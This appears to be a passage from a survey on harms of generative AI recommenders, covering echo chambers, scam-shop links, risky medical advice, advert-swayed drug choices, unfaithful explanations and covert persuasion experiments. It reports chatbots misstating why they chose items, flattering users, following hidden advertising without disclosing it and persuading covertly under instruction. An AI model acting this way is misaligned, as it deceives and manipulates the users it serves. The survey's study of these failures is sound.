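A chatbot can also narrow what people see by changing how they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested this with 115 Americans, who researched a controversial topic such as student debt relief and then wrote a short essay. One group used an ordinary search engine. The other two used a chatbot built on GPT-4, one with links to its sources and one without. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

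For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave sources. People typed three or four queries each, so the chatbot's 15 points is about half a query per person.

This did not change what people said they believed, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But it may have affected how they judged what they read afterwards. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two new articles, one on their own side and one on the other. The gap between the two ratings was 0.8 points for people who had used the search engine and 1.8 to 1.9 for those who had used a chatbot. Nobody rated such articles beforehand, and each group had only about 40 people, so the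 groups could already have differed somewhat before the experiment. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that took the user's side made users' queries even more one-sided.

The chatbot ran on a 2023 model, and current assistants may have different effects. Even so, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a large audit of generative search on Reddit, cites this experiment as evidence that conversational search can increase selective exposure, the preference for information that agrees with one's views. Another audit, *Answer Bubbles* (2026), compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the sources and framing for the same query could differ between systems. Two people could therefore get different accounts of a topic just because they use different products. The audit did not test whether these differences affect what people believe.

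### Opinions that return to the chatbot

Chatbots also learn from conversations with users, whose opinions may already reflect what a chatbot told them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as double counting. In the model, several people each use their own evidence to estimate an unknown quantity. They tell a chatbot their estimates, and it reports a combined estimate to everyone. Each person treats the combined estimate as independent evidence, although it includes their own, and then gives the chatbot a revised estimate. The same error occurs when a recommender is trained on purchases it prompted as if they were independent evidence of taste.

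The group settles on a false answer if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here n is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. Above this threshold, repetition increases the weight of early opinions faster than new evidence can correct them. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The result assumes that nobody notices the double counting. As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people may also give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, so a real system with many users may not cross the threshold.

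The researchers looked for signs of this loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models on another website over a year. If the loop were reducing the variety of ideas, users' messages should become less varied after the site switched to a model trained on newer human data. On all three dates they could test, the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion turned abruptly downwards. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

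This evidence comes from real users rather than simulations, but Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why variety fell at the updates. A new model might, for instance, be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them. The researchers propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension changes the chatbot's answers for some users.

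## Harmful responses

Bias and narrowing show up only across many recommendations, but a single answer can harm the user. The harm comes from the answer's content, such as the name of a shop that takes customers' money and sends nothing. A bare link to that shop can do as much damage as a well-argued case for it, so a response doesn't have to be persuasive to be harmful.

Some harmful responses name products or companies that do not exist, and others send shoppers to fraudulent sellers. Some give advice that would be dangerous for anyone, while others recommend something harmless to most people but harmful to the person asking. An advertiser can also influence an answer that the user takes to be impartial. These problems need different remedies. For example, checking recommendations against a catalogue would catch an invented brand of secateurs, but not a real horror film recommended to an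 eight-year-old.

### Fake shops

In November 2026 The Verge reported a test by Podqi, a company whose business is protecting brands from counterfeits. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. Typical questions were where to buy the brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% gave it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away.

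Podqi gains customers if brands worry about fakes, and it counted risky sites broadly. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that "risky" covered shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address harms nobody until a fraudster buys it. The count also included answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. Of all 6,795 answers, about 9% contained a risky site and roughly 5% recommended one. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so any single figure describes only the time it was measured. Podqi wrote the questions and did not measure how many people followed such links or lost money.

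Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* counted only links that attackers controlled and found a much lower rate, 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Netcraft mostly asked how to log in to a brand's services, not where to shop, so the two rates are not directly comparable. As a security company, it also has a commercial interest in the results. Perplexity did worst in both tests.

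Chatbots gave risky sites 16% of the time when Podqi asked about regional shops and international delivery. They sometimes invented regional shops for brands that have none, and in one case Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links were about twice as common for small brands as for well-known ones. A small brand may therefore lose a sale to a counterfeiter even when a customer asks for the brand by name.

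At least one case has been documented in a deployed product. In June 2026 Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, reported that ChatGPT had linked to copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reported that the copies offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment details and delivered nothing. Russell & Bromley had recently disappeared as an independent retailer, and Android Authority reported that scammers had exploited this. Ask Silver suspected that the scammers had planted pages for the chatbot to find. A ChatGPT representative said that the company had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*. Removing those sites does not prevent other scammers from using the same method.

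Chatbots can also recommend businesses that do not exist. ConsumerAffairs describes an experiment by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, in which AI models recommended a fictional company at rates of up to 100%. A person can look the company up before paying, but that check is lost if an AI agent does the buying. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never did, so current models can avoid the mistake.

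### Dangerous advice

Bad product advice usually costs people money, but it can also put them at risk. The British consumer organisation Which? found that AI had recommended a phone that no longer received security updates, which makes it more vulnerable to hackers. ChatGPT also picked a dash cam with poor night-time footage, although the testers had stressed that they needed high-quality video. In a separate test, Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and health, and found inaccurate and risky advice.

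Bad recommendations can do more harm when they concern where to go for medical care. In a benchmark cited by Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, ChatGPT Health, a consumer assistant, advised less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of true emergencies. Jia and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, which is made for doctors, and found that it tended to err towards caution. A language model can therefore be set up so that its errors tend towards too much care rather than too little, though sending everyone to hospital would also cause problems.

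The way a request is phrased can lead a model to recommend a treatment it rates poorly. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models 19 descriptions of people with mental health problems and asked what treatment to try. The questions came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. Separately, 29 of the models rated the same treatments. Their recommendations mostly agreed with their ratings. But when the question asked for a particular type of treatment, such as a procedure, models more often named an option that they had rated below zero as an initial choice. A request for a procedure presupposes that one is suitable, and the models often accepted that assumption. The audit did not establish which treatments the models should have recommended.

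### Content that is wrong for one person

Ordinary advice on losing weight is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline after people reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. One of them, the activist Sharon Maxwell, said it had recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Many diet websites would give the same advice, so a filter that blocks only content harmful to everybody would probably have let it through.

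Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, built a benchmark for this kind of failure, called SafeRec. It starts from real requests for films on Reddit. An LLM reads each conversation and assigns the user one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore or a need for films suitable for children. The benchmark then looks up each recommended film in two databases compiled by people. One rates sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The risk to a particular user is a weighted average of these ratings, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

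risk = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) / (3 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅))

Here s is a film's rating on one of the five dimensions and w is how much that dimension matters for the user's sensitivity. Suppose the weights for an aversion to gore are 0.75 for violence and 0.25 for frightening scenes. A film with severe violence and mildly frightening scenes has a risk of (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1) / 3, or 0.83. If the violence is moderate, the risk is 0.58. The benchmark counts a risk of 0.66 or more as a violation. The second database records specific triggers, such as needles or the death of an animal, and a match sets the risk to 1.

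| System | Unsuitable films in the top five | Suggested films found in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| NBCRS (fixed list of films) | 53.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| KBRD (fixed list of films) | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after safety training | 1.2% | 7.7% |

The last column shows recall, measured against the films suggested in the original Reddit conversation. More than a third of GPT-5.2's top five recommendations were unsuitable. NBCRS and KBRD, which can only name films from a fixed list, did no better, so the problem does not come from models inventing films.

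These rates depend on the databases. Hao and colleagues asked people to check 50 test cases in which the databases had marked the Reddit suggestions as safe, and the suggestions respected the user's sensitivity in only 74% of them. The paper describes such conflicts as rare, but one case in four suggests that the databases miss many of them. The systems in the comparison also had no step for checking safety. GPT-5.2 might do much better if a developer told it to compare each film with a parents' guide.

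### Harm without a conversation

In a feed or an ordinary search, users may never read the generative model's output. The model captions pictures, labels products or suggests the next search, and other software uses the results. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how harm can arise in such systems. The researchers work at Pinterest, where people search for and save images.

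One framework compares a user's actual traits with those the user has revealed and those the system infers. A representational harm occurs if the system demeans a group or gets a trait wrong, as when someone searching for "bi pride outfit ideas" sees gay pride shirts. A quality-of-service harm occurs if the system ignores a trait that the user mentioned on purpose. For example, GPT-4o was told to expand the search "outfits for women 50+" without mentioning sensitive traits, an instruction meant to prevent offence. It proposed phrases that left out age, such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style", which made the results less useful to these women.

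Herlihy and colleagues add another group, semantic misalignment, in which the model's output does not fit its input. It includes hallucination, or unsupported claims, which matter most when they concern a product's safety. It also includes what the researchers call sanitization, in which the model turns a worrying input into a cheerful output.

They illustrate this with a photograph of litter that includes used syringes. Asked for a brief caption, GPT-4o mentioned "discarded bottles, used syringes, and scattered trash". The researchers then added an instruction to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible, as a platform might do to make its pages pleasant. The new caption began "Join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet" and left out the syringes. If the platform's safety filter checked only captions, because text takes less computation to process than images, it would pass the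 picture, and the recommender would file it under community projects. The picture could then reach a child looking for ideas for a school clean-up, or someone recovering from addiction.

Herlihy and colleagues tested only the captioning step and inferred what would probably follow. Their inference is plausible, because a filter cannot act on information that an earlier step has removed. Under the same instruction, GPT-4o captioned a flooded street with a message about community spirit. In another of the paper's examples, Meta's Llama 3 suggested "outdoor adventures in DMZ border region" to people interested in visiting North Korea, though that border is one of the most heavily guarded in the world. These are selected outputs from older models, and the paper does not report how often such outputs occur.

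### Answers bent by advertising

A chatbot's treatment recommendation can look sound even when a paid advert has influenced it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 as *Ad-verse Effects*. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real drug advert that was clearly labelled as an advert. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same in both versions.

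Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advert and 35% without it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. In a subset where the models explained their choice freely, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advert.

*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), published by a French medical site, found that the effect of adverts on drug recommendations depended heavily on the company that made the model. The effect was more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Responses that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advert's arguments, against 19.4% for other responses. Any defence of a drug will tend to mention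 its known advantages, so this gap does not prove that the models took their reasons from the advert. It would be better to compare these responses with ones that recommended the same drug when no advert was shown.

It is debatable whether these answers harmed anyone. The adverts mostly shifted choices among appropriate drugs, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. The researchers did not study prescriptions, costs or health. A patient could still pay more for no benefit, and could not tell from a medically reasonable answer that an advert had influenced it. The experiment put the advert into the model's input, so a chatbot that displays adverts beside its answers without passing them to the model would avoid this effect.

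Even without adverts, the advice would not be neutral. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports a *Nature Health* study in which five models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over others with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and substantially raised the cost of medicines in a simulation.

### Why ranking scores miss these failures

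The usual scores for recommenders reward a system for finding one or more "right" items but don't account for the rest of the list. Suppose somebody with a phobia of needles asks for a film, and two systems each list five, with the right one in second place. The first system's other four films are comedies, while the second system's are hospital dramas full of injections. Both systems get the same recall, and the same result on any score based on the position of the right film, even though 80% of the second list is unsuitable.

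Real systems with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in safety. In Hao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o with retrieval had almost identical recall, at 8.27% and 8.26%, but their rates of unsuitable films differed by five percentage points. Better general ability does not reliably make responses safer either. PPC Land reports a Stanford study in which leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 made between 11.8 and 14.5 severe errors per 100 medical cases. Larger models and better reasoners scored higher on restraint, but not on safety or completeness.

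In logs of past behaviour, a harmful recommendation can count as a success. If a shopper clicks on a fake shop's 80% discount and pays, the logs record a click and a sale but not the later complaint to the bank. Ranking scores also don't measure the accompanying text, so a false guarantee that the goods are genuine doesn't lower the score.

Hao and colleagues therefore measure violations separately. One of their scores divides each violation by log₂(rank + 1), which gives more weight to the top of the list, where people are most likely to look. The list of hospital dramas has violations in places 1, 3, 4 and 5, so it scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.43 + 0.39, or 2.32. This score can never exceed the number of violations, so some of the paper's figures for it cannot be right. For the smallest model after safety training, the paper reports violations in 0.11% of places, or 0.0055 per list of five, but a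 weighted score of 0.32. Human judges found violations in only 0.43% of that model's top-ten recommendations, so the mistake is probably in the weighted score.

A safety score is just as easy to misread on its own. Before training, the same small model recommended unsuitable games only 1.9% of the time, because it rarely named a game in the catalogue. Training made it far more accurate, and its rate of unsuitable recommendations rose to 7.7%.

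### What safeguards achieve

Limiting a system to its catalogue prevents it from inventing products, and a shop can do this fairly easily because it knows what it sells. This limit does not protect a user with a phobia, as the two systems with fixed lists of films showed. An assistant that searches the whole web has no catalogue, so it would have to verify sellers, for example by checking a shop's address against the brand's own list. This should stop a chatbot from calling a site unconnected to the brand an official shop. The benefit is harder to quantify, because risky answers fell by about two-fifths between Podqi's two rounds but the results do not identify the cause.

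The evidence is strongest for limits specific to each user. Hao and colleagues first had GPT-4o produce lists of films and used the databases to remove the unsuitable ones. They then trained smaller models to write a short note on what to leave out and why, followed by the safe list. In a second stage, they rewarded the models for finding the right films and penalised them for unsuitable ones, especially near the top of the list. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unsuitable films in the top five fell from 21.8% to 2.2% after the first stage and to 1.2% after the second. Its top-ten recall rose from 6.8% to 11.1%, so this model became safer without losing accuracy. GPT-5.2 still had higher recall, at 13.8%.

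*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that users could remove the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all 12 models tested by adding a request of about thirty tokens. The paper argues that educating users is not enough when the sponsored product is harmful. People in distress are also unlikely to know which words to add. Omar and colleagues put the responsibility on developers, who could run the same questions with and without adverts and keep promotional material apart from clinical advice.

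For feeds and search, Herlihy and colleagues recommend screening material before it reaches the generative model and checking each output together with its input. A filter that processed the photograph as well as the caption could detect the missing syringes. They also suggest letting the model decline a task that does not suit the input, and falling back on an older, non-generative system if necessary. They warn against putting many prohibitions in the prompt, because a model may fail to follow some of them or start to sanitize its output. They have not measured how well any of these methods work.

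User-specific limits carry risks that the benchmark does not measure. To avoid recommending a film about self-harm to someone with a history of it, the system needs a record of that history or has to infer it, and a wrong inference could be hurtful or could hide films the person wants to see. If the system stores this information, it becomes some of the most sensitive data that a shop or streaming service holds.

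## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation

An answer can be accurate and safe and still influence users in a way they would object to if they understood it. An assistant that only gives a shopper the weight and price of three pairs of secateurs is informing the shopper. If it gives reasons to buy one pair, it is persuading. If it lists that pair first, or puts it in the basket in advance, while leaving the others easy to choose, it is nudging. Researchers disagree about when this kind of influence becomes manipulation.

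### Can the user resist, and does it suit them?

Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish nudging, manipulation and exploitation by asking whether the user can resist the influence and whether it matches the user's underlying preferences. A nudge meets both conditions. Manipulation is harder to resist, and exploitation does not match the user's underlying preferences.

The same shop page can be a nudge, exploitation or manipulation. Listing the light secateurs first is a nudge if the shopper wants a light pair. It is exploitation if the shop lists them first for their profit margin and a cheaper pair would suit the shopper better. If the shop also hides the other pairs behind several menus, the influence becomes manipulative because it is hard to resist.

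The tests are simple to apply but miss some important differences. A good argument can be hard to resist without being manipulative. Hardly anyone would buy secateurs after being told that the blades snap, for example. People also have conflicting preferences, such as wanting to spend little today and wanting a tool that lasts. Neither test covers whether the user knows about the influence.

### Reasons, hidden influence and carelessness

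*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, looking at how the influence works. It distinguishes two main forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's decision-making. The paper uses "exploitation" differently from the monograph, to mean taking unjust advantage of somebody's circumstances.

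El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation harms the process of deciding even if the decision turns out well. Rational persuasion does not, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome, as when someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know the child is allergic to it. Real conversations often mix manipulation with rational persuasion. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

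The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and could not easily notice. This separates it from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition because some manipulation is obvious. One of his examples is a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

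Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether a salesman had manipulated a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments might prefer educating customers to restraining salesmen. A defender of the view can reply that a person who sees the pressure and gives in has made a decision, though for a bad reason. That reply is weaker for a generated sales pitch, because a shopper may know that the system is selling something without knowing which of their weaknesses the wording targets.

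Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a person to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons they have for doing it. This definition covers many well-meaning people, including parents of small children, and Klenk accepts that such manipulation may often be permissible.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on a definition. They describe four features that one might include, and the difficulties with each:

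- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It may never act on that incentive, so an incentive alone does not amount to manipulation.
- **Intent.** On one account, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can detect the result, foresees it and benefits from it. Researchers can rarely check what a language model foresees. But a definition without intent would include one-off accidents. (Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that learn to manipulate when no designer wanted them to.)
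- **Covertness.** They think manipulation probably has to be covert, but it is unclear what the person must be unaware of. It could be how the system decides, how its developers trained it or that it is there at all.
- **Harm.** To measure harm, one has to know what would have happened otherwise, and "otherwise" could mean a random list, a competitor's list or no list.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can manipulate others without saying anything false. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can mention real recent crashes.

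### Are generative recommenders more manipulative than ranked lists?

The case for saying so can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A generative recommender writes new arguments, while a ranked list only orders what exists.
2. It fits those arguments to the person.
3. It holds a conversation, in which it can build trust and answer doubts.
4. It seems impartial, so users are less on their guard.
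5. Therefore it is more manipulative than a ranked list.

All of these premises come from the monograph except the one about impartiality, which is a natural addition because people may treat a chatbot as an adviser but a shop's website as a seller.

**New arguments.** Ranked lists have always come with product descriptions and adverts written by people whose job is to persuade. An argument written by a generative recommender may also be true, and clearer than the one it replaces. The bigger change is that there are many more arguments, since a shop can now have a different pitch for every customer, and no employee reads them all before they go out. El-Sayed and colleagues give this lack of human review as one reason for caution.

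**Personal fit.** Conventional recommenders already choose items to suit the individual. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, and regard it as part of giving good reasons. Someone with a history of burnout should hear why a break from work would help them in particular, and a shopper whose father has arthritis should hear which secateurs are easy to grip. But personalisation also makes manipulative techniques more effective, because a system that knows a person is anxious can frighten them more easily. Personal fit therefore supports the conclusion only if the system uses such techniques.

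**Conversation.** Users can ask a chatbot about a product's drawbacks, cheaper alternatives and whether anyone paid for the recommendation, which they cannot do with a ranked list. This protects them only if the answers are true. Trust can also make people more receptive to good reasons, but El-Sayed and colleagues see some inherent risk in it because a chatbot can appear to have feelings or a bond with the user that it does not have. It can flatter users, agree with whatever they say and shift their views in steps too small to notice. Conversation is the strongest of the four premises because a ranked list can do very little of this.

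**Apparent impartiality.** A ranked list may seem as neutral as a chatbot's answer, because people can mistake its order for a measurement of quality. Appearing impartial is misleading only if the system is biased. Carroll and colleagues mention one reason chatbots might be worse. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the people who rated their answers during training preferred that tone.

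Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that generative recommenders are more manipulative. The premises better support the claim that these systems are more persuasive, because they show that a generative recommender has more ways to influence people, each of which could also make it a better honest adviser. The conclusion also requires that the operator or the training process uses these abilities to bypass people's judgement. That is plausible for a shop that rewards its assistant only for sales, and less plausible for one that also penalises it when customers return what they bought.

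### Explanations that sell and mislead

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) defines a misleading explanation as one that is both inaccurate and persuasive. An explanation is inaccurate if it contains factual errors or if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the system reached its recommendation. An unfaithful explanation may still be factually correct.

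They illustrate both with the film *The Bourne Identity*. One system recommends it to a fan of *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris", which is a factual error because *Casino Royale* is not set there. Another system tells a fan of James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* that it chose the film because it is an action movie about a spy. The description is correct, but the system did not use any information about the film's content. It recommended the film because other people who liked those spy films also liked this one, and a faithful explanation would have given that reason.

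Unfaithful explanations are easy to produce when one model ranks the items and another writes the explanation. Training on customer reviews makes this worse. *FIRE* (2025) shows that models trained on reviews often produce generic praise or irrelevant details, because reviewers describe their own experience and don't know why a system recommended the item to someone else. Operators may also choose a misleading style on purpose. According to Maes and colleagues, a company might describe its system in terms that make it look more advanced or more respectful of privacy than it is.

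Even if the explanation is unfaithful, the shopper has a good reason to buy the secateurs if they are light and the father's hands are weak. An unfaithful explanation does more harm when it hides something the shopper would want to consider. For example, the ranking might give extra weight to profit margin while the text reads "I chose these because they are easy on older hands". A shopper who knew about the margin would probably look at a second pair. The sentence "these are easy on older hands" gives the same fact about the secateurs without making a claim about why the system chose them.

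An explanation can also be factually correct but cite features the user doesn't care about. For example, it might praise the colour of the handles to someone who asked about grip. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes this problem and notes that existing measures of faithfulness do not detect it. This is mostly a failure to persuade well, so it is less worrying than a false account of the system's motives.

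People may accept a recommendation because of a false explanation. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) therefore included explanations written by a language model that was not allowed to give truthful information about the user's tastes or the recommender's method. It asked participants separately whether an explanation made the system more transparent and whether it convinced them to watch the film. The distinction is useful because an explanation can score well on persuasion and badly on transparency. Maes and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, making the wording less persuasive when the recommender has low confidence in its choice.

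### Four test cases

The definitions classify ordinary situations differently. In the first case below, an assistant gives its real reason for recommending secateurs, and the reason is good. In the second, it labels a pair as sponsored, but its pitch still persuades the shopper. In the third, a sponsor has secretly paid for the recommendation, and the product happens to suit the shopper. In the fourth, a food delivery app lists salads first to improve its customers' diets, though nobody asked it to.

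| Case | Two tests (Deldjoo and colleagues) | Hidden influence | Rational or manipulative (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere explanation | Nudge | Not manipulation | Rational persuasion | Not manipulation |
| Labelled sponsor | Depends on the pitch and the product | Mostly not manipulation | Depends on the pitch | Often manipulation |
| Hidden sponsor, suitable product | Nudge | Manipulation | Probably manipulation | Depends on the pitch |
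| Unrequested salads | Depends on what the user wants | Depends on what the user knows | Depends on the technique | Probably manipulation |

The sincere explanation is acceptable under all four accounts, although "nudge" is an odd word for an argument. Under Klenk's account, it is acceptable only if the reason it gives mattered to whoever designed the pitch. If a company tests a thousand sentences and keeps whichever sells most, the chosen sentence is careless influence even if it is true, because the company would have kept a false one that sold as well.

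When the sponsor is labelled, the shopper knows who is paying. Experiments can test whether labels change what people buy. But the pitch itself can still pressure a shopper who has read the label. "Your father won't have many more summers in the garden" plays on guilt, and would probably be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition with or without a label.

The hidden sponsor causes the sharpest disagreement. The shopper can easily say no and gets a suitable pair, so the influence passes both of the monograph's tests. A definition based on harm would also allow it, unless a better pair was available. Yet most people would feel misled if they learned about the payment, because they took a paid recommendation for advice and might otherwise have checked it more carefully. This is a serious weakness in the two tests, since hidden payment is one of the main risks for users of a shopping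 assistant.

The app's salad recommendations are a difficult case because they are well meant. They suit a customer who is trying to eat better but not one who has been looking forward to pizza all day. Klenk counts paternalist designers as manipulators if they choose a method because it works rather than because it gives people a reason. Maes and colleagues warn that users may reject even well-meant attempts to broaden their tastes if these seem manipulative. As a practical solution, Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them and later whether they approve of the change. For example, a customer who has switched on a "help me eat better" setting has asked for the salads. This doesn't work for every wish, since a platform may profit from ignoring what users say.

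For recommenders, a reasonable compromise is to call influence manipulative if it is hidden or hard to resist and works around the user's own judgement. This definition covers the hidden sponsor and the appeal to guilt, but not the sincere explanation. It covers the salad example only if customers cannot tell that the app is favouring salads. Steering is a broader, more neutral term for moving a user's choice towards an option that the operator or a sponsor prefers, whether or not the user notices. The salad example and both sponsored recommendations count as steering.

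### The legal test in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation outright. As Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, sets out, Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
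3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities, again if significant harm is reasonably likely. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, this prohibition covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

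Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission's guidelines require only that the system deploy such techniques, not that anyone meant to deceive, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This avoids having to prove what a company or a model intended. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had pointed out that including intent has the advantage of separating systematic manipulation from influence that happens by chance.

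The guidelines also protect lawful persuasion, which may appeal to both reason and emotion but must explain the system's objectives and how it works. An assistant that says it chose a product for comfort, when it actually chose it for its profit margin, would have trouble meeting this requirement. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative" provided it does not use prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities.

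The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what a shopping assistant might do. A hidden sponsor who sells somebody a suitable £20 pair of secateurs has deceived them, but the harm is far too small to qualify. The prohibition therefore does not cover process harm on its own, which El-Sayed and colleagues say makes manipulation objectionable even when the outcome is good. The salads would be outside the prohibition for the same reason. An assistant that hid its commission while talking someone in debt into a ruinous loan would be a much stronger candidate, possibly under both provisions.

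The list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness, grief and an anxious temperament, although a conversational system may be well placed to detect them. A system that exploited a widower's grief could still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but only if its technique was manipulative or deceptive and the likely harm was significant. Otherwise, shoppers have to rely on other laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data.

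## Experiments on how far AI conversation changes choices and beliefs

Researchers can test whether an assistant steers choices by randomly assigning people to different assistants and comparing what each group chooses. They need this comparison because nobody can observe what a given person would have chosen without the steering. Such experiments have covered books, purchases at a large online retailer, and political opinions and donations.

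### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each person picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. They cost $7.40 on average, but participants paid nothing. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored.

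About 400 people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Four other groups of about the same size talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbot answered each request with a row of five matching books. For one group, it put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the second, it also had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third group talked to the same persuasive chatbot but received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. For the fourth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

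| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Kept it after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
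| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

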